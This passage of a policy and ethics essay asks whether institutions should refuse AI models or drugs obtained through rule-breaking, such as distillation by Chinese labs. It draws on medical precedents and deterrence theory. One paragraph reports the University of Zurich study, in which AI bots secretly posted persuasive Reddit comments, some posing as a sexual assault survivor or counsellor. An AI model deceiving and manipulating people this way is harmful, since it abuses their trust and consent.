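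The Senate's proposal comes closer, because it would cover any model "substantially derived" from those of developers such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent, whether through fine-tuning, merging or distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). It is much like Mukherjee and Chang's rule for tainted successors and would raise the same problem of proving where a model came from. As of October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

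The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 on April 22 (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026), but the bill has moved slowly since. Some Chinese coverage reported in July that the House had passed it, but Hansen was still urging Congress to do so in mid-November. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists three export-control bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the defence bill, and H.R. 8283 isn't among them.

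Under the bill, officials would have to vote on adding a company to the Entity List only if it distilled American models after the government had finished an initial assessment, which would give developers fair warning. The president could also block all of a company's dealings in the United States over earlier distillation, but the U.S. House of Representatives' text exempts sales of food, medicine and medical devices. If the hypothetical laboratory had distilled an American model to design its drug, patients could still buy the drug. The Namibia exception similarly limits the harm that non-recognition does to ordinary people.

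The bill doesn't explicitly ban using the resulting models. Americans couldn't pay a blocked company for access, but it is less clear whether they could download weights that the company gives away.

The Entity List is an export blacklist, so it restricts what a company can buy from the United States but does not restrict the company's customers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025. The administration then held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou reports that the administration had listed nobody over distillation by October 2026.

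In November the Commerce Department added seven companies, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, to its export blacklist, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department cited a risk that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that it did not say any diversion had occurred. A separate rule would extend each listing to companies that a listed firm owns, but the department has suspended it until January 10, 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). For now, a listed developer could try to buy through a subsidiary.

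A developer who saw all this would probably estimate a fairly low chance of refusal (r in the earlier formula). Officials had reached a decision about DeepSeek, but diplomatic concerns then interfered with it.

### Models that anyone can download

Several of the accused companies publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download and run them without permission. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) writes that the release of one such model, Kimi K3, compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle.

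Refusing to use an open-weight model puts less pressure on its developer than a cotton ban puts on growers. When American clothing companies stop buying Xinjiang cotton, the growers have to find other customers and may have to accept a lower price. When an American company declines to download a free model, it gives up all the model's benefits, but the developer loses no sale and may not even notice, and everyone else can still download the model.

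Refusing tainted AI also puts a country's own firms at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. Suppose a translation software firm in that country pays $1 million a year to use a lawful model, while a foreign rival spends $300,000 running an equally good tainted model on its own computers. The law-abiding firm has to charge more or earn less. Chen and Li mention that nearly 200 American startups have urged their government not to cut off Chinese open models, for a similar reason.

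Publishing weights attracts engineers, investors and paying customers for the version the developer runs itself, and refusal could take those benefits away. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, in which Chinese models had more weekly use than American ones for 19 weeks in a row up to early September. OpenRouter's users are mostly programmers comparing models, and the figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they are a poor measure of the whole market. But they show that many customers outside the government are not refusing Chinese models. And if the government banned payments to Moonshot, an American hosting company could often run the same weights and offer the same service.

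Enforcement would also be difficult. Customs officers can open a shipping container and a laboratory can test a shirt, but a company can download a model in minutes, adjust it, rename it and run it where no inspector will see it.

### How large must a coalition be?

Hufbauer and his colleagues found that sanctions were generally no more successful when more countries joined, partly because governments look for allies when the goal is already hard. Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan studied more cases and concluded in 2009 that multilateral sanctions do succeed more often. When countries refuse tainted AI, their number matters less than how much of the developer's gain they control.

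The deterrence formula gives a rough idea of how large a coalition must be. Suppose again that a breach is worth $100 million and the lawful route $60 million. The American agencies have already named the companies, so discovery is certain, but they can't collect a fine in China. Refusal therefore has to take away more than $40 million. If 90% of the developer's gain comes from sales and it can't replace any it loses, the coalition needs to control more than 44% of those sales. The threshold rises to 67% if the developer replaces a third of the lost sales elsewhere, and to 89% if it replaces half.

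On these figures, a coalition without China could not deter a developer that makes 70% of its sales there, because the coalition would control at most 30% of those sales. Refusal would also fail to deter a developer that publishes its weights mainly for prestige or influence and gets only 30% of its gain from sales, because it would lose just $30 million even if every customer in the world refused.

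Withholding what a developer needs takes a much smaller coalition, because only a few companies in a handful of countries make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Congress is close to using this advantage. One of the three bills that Faisal describes would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months. Another would restrict chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their rules with those of the United States. If they didn't, the United States would apply its controls to their companies, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The Dutch government has objected, so forming even a small coalition may require some coercion.

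AI companies can also withhold the outputs that others distil. Zhou reports that Anthropic now limits how users can extract its models' reasoning and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic says this cut the reasoning that distillers could collect by 90 to 99%, but also lost it some revenue and disrupted honest customers. It wants its American competitors to do the same, since distillers can otherwise move to whichever model is least protected. A bipartisan bill would help companies coordinate by having the government write common guidance (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

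These measures seem to worry Chinese developers more than any procurement ban has. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* attributed their sudden difficulties to tighter limits on chips and on access to American models. But these limits can only hold back future models, so anyone who has already downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it.

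## Is it wrong to use results obtained by wrongdoing?

Someone may refuse to download Kimi K3 because they think it wrong to benefit from somebody else's fraud, even though refusing puts no real pressure on Moonshot. People have argued about this objection most in medicine, where doctors have had to decide whether to use knowledge that other doctors gained by abusing or killing people.

### Contributing, encouraging and merely benefiting

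Someone is complicit in a wrong if they contribute to it without being the main wrongdoer. A cloud company that knowingly rents chips to a laboratory for a secret training run is complicit in the breach. A hospital that first hears of the laboratory after the run has ended isn't, because nothing it does now can contribute to the run.

The hospital could still become complicit in later breaches. *What is complicity?*, a summary of work by the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, explains that condoning a wrong becomes complicity when it encourages further harm. Suppose a health service announced that it would buy any drug that worked, however the maker found it. If a laboratory then broke the limit because of that promise, the health service would share some responsibility. This reason overlaps with deterrence, since it depends on what developers do next.

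A patient who takes the drug after a court has dissolved the laboratory merely benefits from the wrongdoing. Butt's *On Benefiting from Injustice* is an early defence of the view that innocent people who gain from an injustice can owe something to its victims. Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, think that benefiting isn't enough to create such a duty. In one of their examples, Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, who knows nothing about the theft but still has to give the car back. In another, Bill runs into a café to escape a terrorist's bomb and meets Susan there, and they go on to start a very profitable business. Barry and Wiens think that Bill and Susan owe the bombing's victims nothing special, even though they gained from it.

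Barry and Wiens explain the difference by whether keeping the benefit sustains the victim's harm. John stays without a car as long as Susan keeps it, but closing the business wouldn't heal anyone. Barry and Wiens also count benefits from an unfair practice, such as a promotion at a law firm that systematically holds women back.

On this account, a patient who takes the drug is like the couple in the café, because nobody gets anything back if the patient goes without it. A company with an exclusive licence to sell the drug is more like the man who got the promotion. Its lead over competitors who obeyed the limit comes from the breach, and those competitors are at a disadvantage for as long as the lead lasts.

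Even when a beneficiary owes something, Barry and Wiens describe the duty as one of making things better for the victim. Susan wouldn't fulfill it by pushing the car off a cliff. Their argument therefore supports compensation much more readily than it supports refusal.

Their account covers only innocent beneficiaries and sets aside victims who have died. A hospital that knows about the training run when it orders the drug isn't innocent in quite their sense. Goodin and Pasternak, in *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing*, argue that even people who can't avoid a benefit may do wrong if they intend, in certain ways, to gain from the wrongdoing. A health service that planned its budget around drugs it expected from illegal training runs might be an example.

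### The Dachau hypothermia data

In 1942 and 1943, Nazi doctors at the Dachau concentration camp kept prisoners in tanks of bitterly cold water, or naked in freezing weather, and then tried to revive some of them. The German armed forces wanted to know how to save airmen who came down in cold seas. Caplan (2021), in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?*, writes that the doctors experimented on 300 to 400 prisoners and killed about 80.

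The Allies were the first to use the results of the Nazi experiments. According to NOVA Online, Leo Alexander, a US Army doctor who wrote a report on the experiments in 1945, wanted American air-sea rescue services to adopt the Nazi doctors' method of rapid rewarming in hot water immediately, though he later decided the results were undependable. Caplan found that the armed forces of many countries had used them. Scientists cited them too, and according to Gillam, in *Is it ethical to use data from Nazi medical experiments?*, citations from the 1950s to the 1980s gave readers no hint of what the experiments had been.

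The argument became public in 1988. Robert Pozos, a hypothermia researcher at the University of Minnesota, had spent years cooling volunteers, but he could not ethically cool them to the near-lethal temperatures that the Dachau report covered. The Los Angeles Times' *Can Evil Beget Good?* describes him as eager for the answers and horrified by their source. He wanted to republish the data with a discussion of the ethics, but the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* refused. In the same period, 22 scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency protested against the agency's plan to use data from Nazi experiments with phosgene, a poison gas that is also an industrial chemical. The head of the agency sided with them and rejected the data.

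Berger (1990), in *Nazi Science*, found critical shortcomings in the hypothermia experiments, including poor methods and an inconsistent report, as well as evidence that the experimenters had falsified data. The news agency JTA quotes his conclusion that the data "cannot advance science or save human lives".

If Berger was right, people had spent years agonising over whether to give up worthless results. This is a good reason to check reliability before arguing about ethics, especially since a developer who lies about a training run may lie about its results too. But the moral question remains, because other tainted results are accurate. Caplan still believes that competent scientists ran the hypothermia experiments and meant to produce valid data.

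Berger's article appeared in the journal that had turned Pozos down. A reader complained in a 1991 letter, *Nazi science*, that the journal had published the data it was supposed to ban. The complaint is partly fair, but Berger could hardly have shown that the data were unreliable without describing them.

### An accurate atlas

The American Medical Association's *Release of Data from Unethical Experiments* (2022) holds that doctors should "virtually never" publish data from cruel and inhumane experiments. It allows an exception only when scientists have validated the data, no other data of the kind exists, and people would certainly die without it. Anyone who then publishes the data must disclose where it came from, describe what was unethical, justify using it, and show respect for the victims.

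Eduard Pernkopf's anatomical atlas is a harder case than the Dachau experiments because it is very accurate. Pernkopf was a committed Nazi who ran the anatomy institute at the University of Vienna. Under him, the institute received the bodies of at least 1,377 executed people, many of them political prisoners, and his artists probably painted some of these bodies for the atlas.

In 1997 the university wrote to libraries that owned the atlas, warning that it might show victims of the Nazis. The letter left each library to decide "whether and in what way" to use it. The library described in *Body of evidence* moved its copies from the ordinary shelves to its history of medicine collection, where librarians now use them to teach students about ethics.

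The AMA's ethics council thought in 1998 that modern photographs and computer models could replace Pernkopf's atlas and were better for teaching. Some surgeons disagree. One of them, Susan Mackinnon, couldn't find the nerve causing a patient's severe pain during an operation until she consulted the atlas. Afterward, the patient was free of pain for the first time in years. In a survey of nerve surgeons published in 2019, 13% said they currently used the atlas. The council may have been right about teaching but wrong about rare operations, so it matters who decides whether a tainted result can be replaced, and for which purpose.

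Mackinnon and her colleagues also asked Joseph Polak, a rabbi who survived the Holocaust as a child, for a ruling. He concluded in 2017 that surgeons may use the atlas to save lives or relieve suffering, as long as they disclose exactly what the drawings are. Most surgeons can meet his standard more easily than the AMA's, because it covers patients who are in severe pain but not dying.

### The EPA's one-way exception

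The EPA now has binding rules about unethical human studies. Pesticide companies had been paying volunteers to take small doses of their products, hoping to show that the legal limits were stricter than necessary. Congress intervened in 2005, and the EPA's rules took effect the following year.

EPA's rules treat old and new studies differently. The agency must not rely on an older study if there is clear and convincing evidence that it was fundamentally unethical, or that it fell short of the standards of its own time in a way that put participants at greater risk or impaired their consent. The burden is reversed for studies begun after April 7, 2006, which the agency can't use unless it has enough information to determine that the researchers substantially complied with the rules. This seems fair, because researchers who started after that date knew what records they would need. A separate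 rule excludes studies that deliberately exposed children or pregnant or nursing women.

EPA's *Criteria and procedure for decisions to protect public health* allows one exception. The agency must first consult its Human Studies Review Board and allow public comment. The data must be crucial to a decision to protect public health through a stricter restriction than the agency could otherwise justify. The agency must also publish a full explanation of its decision, including what was wrong with the study.

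The exception therefore covers only restrictions. The EPA can use an unethical study to restrict a pesticide if the study shows that the pesticide is more dangerous than anyone thought, but a company gains nothing by paying for an unethical study that shows its pesticide is safer. An AI regulator could similarly use an unlawful model's records as evidence that other models are dangerous, but not as evidence that they are safe. This rule wouldn't help with the drug, though, because a new treatment protects health by giving people something, not by restricting it.

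### Transplants from executed prisoners

China used organs from executed prisoners for many years. International standards forbid this because a prisoner awaiting execution can't freely consent. *Compliance with ethical standards in the reporting of donor sources* (Rogers, Robertson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 445 papers in English-language journals that reported on 85,477 heart, liver and lung transplants in mainland China.

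Of these papers, 92.5% didn't report whether the organs came from executed prisoners, and 99% didn't report that the donors had consented. Yet 73% reported approval from an ethics committee. The committees had presumably considered the patients who received the organs but not where the organs came from. Nineteen papers claimed that no prisoners were involved, but together they included 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme.

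The review called for journals to retract all 445 papers until somebody had investigated each one. By October 2025 they had retracted 44, or about 10%, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature*. Thirteen of those retractions came in 2025, and Rogers thinks this was because a volunteer from a campaign group had started emailing the journals. Her team hadn't contacted them in 2019. Some of the 173 journals the review had named never replied to the volunteer.

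Journals can also retract a paper because evidence is missing. Transplant International's *Retraction* (2026) withdrew a 2015 paper about emergency liver transplants at a hospital in Guangzhou between 2006 and 2010. The researchers and their institution hadn't answered repeated requests to show that the donors weren't prisoners, though the journal hadn't proved that they were. The suspicion was reasonable, because researchers who had studied earlier transplants at the same hospital had admitted, in PLOS ONE's *Retraction* (2019), that most organs there from 2004 to 2008 came from executed prisoners.

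*Against the use and publication of contemporary unethical research* (Higgins, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) argues that it is sometimes justifiable to use the results of past abuses, but not of ongoing ones. Citations reward the researchers, and doctors who adopt the findings may increase demand for unethical transplants. On this basis, *Clamping down on unethical research* (Rogers, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2020) called for journals to stop publishing any Chinese research on organ transplants, because nobody could verify where the organs came from. Two of that paper's four authors have roles in a campaign group against transplant abuse. A reply, *Is it unethical to publish data from Chinese transplant research?*, agrees that taking organs from prisoners without consent is a crime against humanity, but treats using the data as morally complex.

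Caplan once held that doctors could use data from the Dachau experiments if there were no other way to save a life. Caplan, Rockman and Turka later announced that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* would reject research on human organ transplants without proof that donors had freely consented. These positions are compatible because a journal could reasonably fear that publishing such research would encourage more killing for organs in China, whereas using the Dachau data would not lead to more experiments there.

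### Two experiments that went ahead anyway

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, an international summit had called it irresponsible to attempt such births. A Chinese court found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics documents, and it sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

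At least two leading journals considered He Jiankui's paper on the twins whose embryos he had edited, and neither published it. *MIT Technology Review* printed excerpts in 2019, with comments from experts who doubted that he had achieved the edit he wanted. Patients lost very little when the journals rejected the paper, since doctors already had safer ways to stop a father from passing HIV to his children. But the twins' doctors may need to know exactly what he changed. It would be cruel to keep such data from the people it describes, though journals can still refuse to publish it.

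The University of Zurich's study was much less harmful. Its researchers tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post opinions and invite others to argue. Over four months, their bots posted 1,783 comments without telling anyone. Some bots pretended to be a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

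The moderators learned about the experiment only afterwards. In April 2025 they made it public and filed an ethics complaint. They also asked the university to block publication, fearing that it would encourage more such experiments. The researchers argued that their findings would help people defend themselves against manipulation. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish.

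By then a draft had circulated, and news sites were repeating its claim that the bots were "three to six times more persuasive" than humans. The researchers' decision not to publish left that figure in public without a full paper that other scientists could check. It might have been better to publish the methods and data with a plain account of what the researchers did, without crediting them. On the other hand, the study was probably replaceable. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had measured AI persuasion using old posts from the same forum, without experimenting on its users.

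### Respect, consent and waste

A common objection to using such results is that it treats the victims as tools a second time. *Indignity of Nazi data* (Farahani and Janhonen, 2024) sets out a version based on Kant's ethics, in which later researchers treat the victims as a resource they haven't finished exploiting. But people don't always object to getting some good out of a terrible wrong. As Gillam points out, murder victims sometimes become organ donors, and nobody considers that inappropriate.

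Consent probably explains much of the difference. The donor or the donor's family agreed to the transplant. Farahani and Janhonen describe the philosopher Quinn's proposal to give victims or their families control over data from Nazi experiments. Quinn reasons that the experimenters took away the victims' dignity by taking away their control, so returning control can restore some of that dignity.

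This idea would have settled the Reddit case if the researchers had asked users afterwards whether they could keep the data. It works less well if nobody knows who the victims were, as with most of the bodies in Pernkopf's atlas, or if two survivors disagree. Consent given afterwards can remove only the victims' own objection to using the results. It can't make the original experiment acceptable, and a journal might still worry about encouraging the next researcher to do the same.

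If nobody can ask the victims, acknowledgement is the usual substitute. The AMA warns that silence can look like denial, and Caplan observes that useful tainted information tends to become part of ordinary medical knowledge until nobody can see where it came from. Refusing to mention the Dachau experiments would make that worse. But acknowledgement takes little effort, and the AMA accepts that a disclaimer doesn't rectify anything. *When Research Serves Good Purposes* argues that researchers should also consider using the results to benefit the victims, their descendants or the group they came from. Farahani and Janhonen would leave out the original researchers' names and ask anyone who cites the data to support education in medical ethics.

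The need of living patients is by itself a good reason to use the Dachau data. Some people also argue that refusing the data would mean the victims had suffered for nothing, but this argument is weak. The prisoners never chose to take part, so they didn't suffer for the sake of medical knowledge, and Farahani and Janhonen object that the argument measures the prisoners' lives by how useful they were as research subjects.

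The argument is much stronger when people chose to take part. The volunteers in the clinical trials of the laboratory's drug accepted risks so that other patients could have it. If they knew nothing about the illegal training run, refusing the drug would waste their contribution.

### Stolen records and broken limits

These reasons are strongest when an AI developer harmed identifiable people. Suppose a laboratory trained a diagnostic model on stolen patient records, and the model sometimes reveals their contents. A hospital that runs the model continues the harm, much as Susan does by keeping the car. The patients can say whether they object, and if some do, the developer can retrain the model without their records. Telling users about the theft wouldn't be enough while the model still revealed patients' private information.

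If the laboratory only exceeded a limit on computation and no accident followed, most of these reasons don't apply. Nobody's body or records went into the model, so using it can't insult a particular person. Refusing the drug also can't undo the risk the public bore. One remaining reason is to avoid complicity in later breaches, which depends on whether other developers are watching. The other is fairness to competitors who obeyed the limit, which a court could deal with by taking away the laboratory's patent.

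Something like the victims' consent is possible even here. The legislature that set the limit on the public's behalf could also decide for the public that patients may have the drug. It would have more authority to decide this than a hospital or a journal, though it couldn't speak for people in other countries who were exposed to the same risk.

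## Does the deterrence case survive once the violator is gone?

People call a violator "gone" in several different situations, and in most of them refusing the benefits can still deter somebody, even though deterrence looks like an odd reason to refuse a drug whose maker no longer exists.

### Four meanings of "gone"

| What has happened | Can refusal deter the same violator? | Can refusal deter others? |
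|---|---|---|
| The violator has dissolved, but successors hold the model | Yes, if the same people are behind the successor | Yes |
| The violator has served its full punishment | Yes | Yes |
| The violator is dead or destroyed | No | Yes |
| No future violator is possible | No | No |

When a company dissolves, its founders and its model often remain in business. The founders can start another company, and whoever buys the model can keep selling its output. The buyer's money also goes to the violator's creditors, and perhaps its investors. If creditors and investors expect that the model can be sold whatever happens to the company, they have little reason to ask how the company trained it.

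A violator that has served its punishment can offend again, so specific deterrence still matters. Whether refusal adds anything depends on what counts as full punishment. If the laboratory paid a fine large enough to make the breach unprofitable, refusal adds little. But if it paid a statutory maximum of $20 million and kept a gain of $100 million, other developers will treat the fine as the price of a breach. Being punished doesn't entitle the laboratory to keep that gain, just as a thief who has served his sentence must still return what he stole.

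If the violator has died or been destroyed, refusing the benefits can no longer deter that violator, but it can still deter others. The drug case is close to this if the laboratory's staff never attempt such a project again.

Deterrence ends completely only when nobody could commit another breach, which might happen if the legislature repealed the limit on computation. Even then, developers considering breaking other rules might notice how institutions had responded to this breach, though the effect would probably be weak.

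### Counting the breaches that refusal prevents

After a breach, an institution that cares only about deterrence should refuse the benefit if

expected number of breaches prevented × harm of each breach > benefit forgone.

Suppose ten other developers could each break the limit, a breach does 200 units of harm, and the drug does 50 units of good. If refusing the drug lowers each developer's chance of a breach by 2 percentage points, it prevents 0.2 breaches on average, or 40 units of harm. This is less than the good the drug does, so hospitals should accept it. If refusal lowers each chance by 3 points, it prevents 60 units of harm, and hospitals should refuse.

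The break-even point is 2.5 percentage points. It would be 25 points if only one other developer could break the limit, and 0.25 points if a hundred could.

Whether the violator still exists hardly affects this calculation. If the laboratory had survived and were as likely to offend as the others, there would be eleven potential violators and the break-even point would be about 2.3 points. Dissolving the laboratory raises it to 2.5.

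The arithmetic is easy, but the studies of excluded evidence suggest that nobody could measure the difference between 2 points and 3. The effect may also be uneven. If a developer will obey only when it puts the chance of refusal at 67% or more, a refusal that raises its estimate from 40% to 50% won't change its plans, but one that raises it from 60% to 70% might.

The test also assumes that institutions would refuse the next product. If they would accept it, preventing the next breach also means losing a benefit of 50, so each prevented breach saves only 150. The break-even fall then rises to 3.3 points, so a fall of 3 points no longer justifies refusal.

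### A promise that is costly to keep

A promise to refuse, made before any breach, can influence the developer who is about to decide as well as those who come later.

Suppose a single developer has a 30% chance of breaking the limit if it expects institutions to accept its product, with the same harm of 200 and benefit of 50. The expected net harm to society is 0.3 × (200 − 50) = 45. If institutions credibly commit to refusing the product, and this cuts the chance of a breach to 10%, the expected net harm falls to 0.1 × 200 = 20, so the commitment is worth making. But if the developer breaks the limit anyway, the harm has already happened, and institutions can still gain 50 by accepting the product.

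Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A policy is best to announce beforehand but no longer best to carry out when the moment comes.

With these figures, though, the commitment is worth making only if it lowers the chance of a breach below 22.5%, since 0.225 × 200 is 45. More generally, the proportional reduction in the chance of a breach has to exceed the benefit divided by the harm, which here is a quarter. If the drug were worth 150, the chance would have to fall by more than three quarters, from 30% to below 7.5%. So a commitment to refuse very valuable products is hard to justify even before anyone is tempted to break it.

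*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic analysis of time inconsistency. One of its examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never build dams or levees there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the best policy, and people who foresee this go ahead and build. A laboratory that breaks the limit can likewise expect institutions to abandon their refusal once patients are waiting for its drug.

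Kydland and Prescott's mathematical version has two periods. People choose an action x<sub>1</sub> in the first period, partly based on the policy π<sub>2</sub> that they expect in the second. A policymaker who waits until the second period treats x<sub>1</sub> as fixed, and therefore ignores how the expectation of π<sub>2</sub> affected it. Choosing this way gives the best overall result only if π<sub>2</sub> has no influence on x<sub>1</sub>, or if changing x<sub>1</sub> makes no difference to society's welfare. Otherwise, a policymaker can weigh all the future effects of her decision correctly and still produce a worse outcome than a fixed rule would.

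Their patent example is even closer to the drug case. Once somebody has invented a drug, patients would gain if every manufacturer could copy it immediately. Governments enforce the patent anyway, making patients pay more for that drug, because they want people to invent others. They do so even if the inventor has died, since a patent can pass to heirs or belong to a company. Refusing to use a drug at all is a much greater sacrifice for patients, however, because a patented drug is usually expensive but still available.

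### Can it be right to carry out a threat that has failed?

Kydland and Prescott explain why a government might want to bind itself. But an official facing patients who need the drug still has to decide whether to keep the promise. Philosophers have debated a similar decision about nuclear war.

The strategist Thomas Schelling had pointed out that someone trying to deter an opponent can gain by having fewer options, by lacking information or even by being irrational. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considered the moral side of the problem. He imagined a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might even destroy the human race. Kavka drew three paradoxical conclusions:

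- It can be right to form an intention to do something that would be wrong to do.
- A rational and morally good person can't form that intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it.
- It can therefore be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself, for instance by becoming someone who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives.

A health minister who threatens to withhold a drug from patients faces a much milder version of this problem. The patients did nothing wrong, and the minister may know that she would give in.

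However, David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, stresses that retaliation might still serve a real purpose when the time comes, in which case there is no paradox. Refusing the drug serves a purpose if enough other developers are watching. In the earlier example, the minister can simply refuse if doing so would lower each developer's chance of a breach by 3 points. She faces the paradox if refusing would lower it by only 2 points, or if nobody is left to deter.

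In cases that really are paradoxical, Lewis agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention and wrong to act on it, because these are separate acts. On this view, hospitals could be right to commit themselves to refusing tainted drugs and wrong to refuse one after the commitment had failed to deter its developer. The position is coherent, but the commitment won't deter developers much if they expect hospitals to accept the drug once it exists.

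The philosopher David Gauthier at first took the opposite view. According to MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt an intention, it is also rational to carry it out, as long as nothing unforeseen has happened. MacIntosh describes Mark Vorobej's objection that a disposition to retaliate is the best one to have before an attack, but by the same reasoning, the best disposition once the attack has come is not to retaliate.

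Gauthier later withdrew part of his defence. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) distinguishes threats from assurances with an example of two farmers. One farmer assures his neighbour that he will help with her harvest if she first helps with his. Once she has helped, he has to do some work to keep his word, but he is still better off than if he had never given it.

A failed threat is different, because carrying it out can hurt the person who made it. Suppose the farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane if his neighbour stops doing her part, and she stops anyway. If he then stops too, neither has a usable lane, and he is worse off than if he had never made the threat. Gauthier concluded that carrying out a single failed threat of this kind is normally irrational, so a rational person who knows this can't sincerely make it.

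But he thought a general policy of making and carrying out threats could be rational. A company that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices may lose money on one occasion and still gain from the policy overall. Suppose, as in the example with one developer, that committing to refuse saves society 25 units a year. Over ten years it saves 250, even after allowing for the one breach expected in that time. A regulator who has to refuse a drug worth 50 units can therefore still think the policy worthwhile.

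Gauthier made an exception for threats he called "apocalyptic", which would do more harm if carried out than the whole policy could do good. By that standard, a policy that saves 250 over ten years can't justify refusing a cure worth 1,000. A rational regulator couldn't sincerely threaten to refuse the cure, and a developer could work this out.

MacIntosh thinks the real question is what it is rational to want. He argues that someone should change her preferences if doing so would better satisfy the ones she has now. A regulator could approximate this by appointing officials who value upholding the limit for its own sake, since they would refuse the drug without inner conflict. This looks like a mild form of the self-corruption Kavka described, though supporters might call it integrity.

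MacIntosh returned to the dispute after Gauthier's revision. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, he found problems with both of Gauthier's theories and offered an alternative. Gauthier's later view seems the most useful for institutions because they usually act under general policies and can judge a refusal as part of one. It also gives them a reason to limit those policies to refusals they could bear to carry out.

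### Rule worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule worship" for following a rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good. He was criticising a version of utilitarianism that judges acts by whether they follow generally beneficial rules. His criticism would fit a hospital that let patients die to uphold a rule against tainted drugs, even though this deterred nobody.

Kavka describes a related dilemma for people who judge acts by rules. They can include a rule that requires the most useful act whenever the stakes are enormous, which brings back the paradoxes of deterrence, or leave it out and give too little weight to disasters. A rule of refusal has the same difficulty. If it exempts drugs that would save many lives, developers know which drugs to aim for. If it exempts none, hospitals may have to sacrifice many patients to uphold it.

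Supporters of refusal can reply that well-meaning violators care about what happens after they are gone. If institutions accept the benefits once a violator is gone, a developer that wants patients treated can achieve that by breaking the limit, publishing the drug's structure and closing down.

If institutions are certain to refuse the benefits, the value of a breach to the medical charity in the earlier example falls to 40, below the 60 it gets from obeying. If they make an exception for violators that no longer exist, and the charity doesn't mind closing, a breach is worth about 90, so the threat of refusal no longer deters it.

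This is a good reason not to announce such an exception. But it doesn't by itself show that hospitals should refuse the drug after this charity has closed, since refusing can no longer change what the charity did. Smart's criticism applies if no other charities are considering the same plan, but if some are, refusing may save more people than it harms, in which case the criticism doesn't apply.

### What the law does when the wrongdoer has gone

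Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt when the FTC ordered it to delete its algorithms. It had helped collect data from at least 250,000 users of a Facebook app and from 50 to 65 million of their friends. At first, half of the people surveyed refused to give the app access to their profiles. The company and its partners then added a false promise that the app wouldn't download their names or any other identifying information.

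The company filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, and the FTC issued its complaint in July 2019. Nobody answered the complaint, so the commissioners decided the case by default in a 5–0 vote.

The FTC's *Final Order*, issued in November 2019, binds the company and its "successors and assigns". It requires them to delete the data and any algorithms or equations that originated even partly from it, unless a government agency asks them to keep the material. It also forbids them to receive "any benefit" from the data. The order lasts until at least November 2039.

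In *Opinion of the Commission*, Commissioner Noah Phillips justified the order as a way to remedy the violations and keep them from recurring. He cited earlier rulings that let the FTC write an order broad enough to stop a company from doing something similar. He didn't argue that the order would deter other companies.

Acting against a bankrupt company had a practical purpose because the data had outlasted it. Facebook had demanded deletion after news reports in 2015, and the app's developer and an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica certified that they had complied. According to Phillips, other people or companies still had the data or models based on it. The order is therefore a precedent for cases in which a successor might hold the model. It is a weaker precedent for refusing a drug to deter people unconnected to the violator. It also doesn't clearly cover someone who has a copy but is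 neither a successor nor working with the company.

In *Citicorp Industrial Credit v. Brock* (1987), the Supreme Court went further and blocked the sale of harmless goods after their maker had failed. Citicorp had agreed to lend up to $11 million to a clothing manufacturer, Ely, with Ely's inventory as security. Ely closed its factories on February 19, 1985, having paid its workers nothing since late January, and Citicorp took possession of the clothes. The Labor Department stopped Citicorp from selling the clothes made in those weeks, using a federal labour law that bars "any person" from shipping goods across state lines if the workers who made them weren't paid the minimum wage or overtime they were owed.

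The Court sided with the Labor Department, seven to two. Citicorp argued that Congress had meant the ban only for guilty parties. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the majority, replied that the law made exceptions for transport companies and for buyers who had relied in good faith on the producer's written assurance, but none for lenders.

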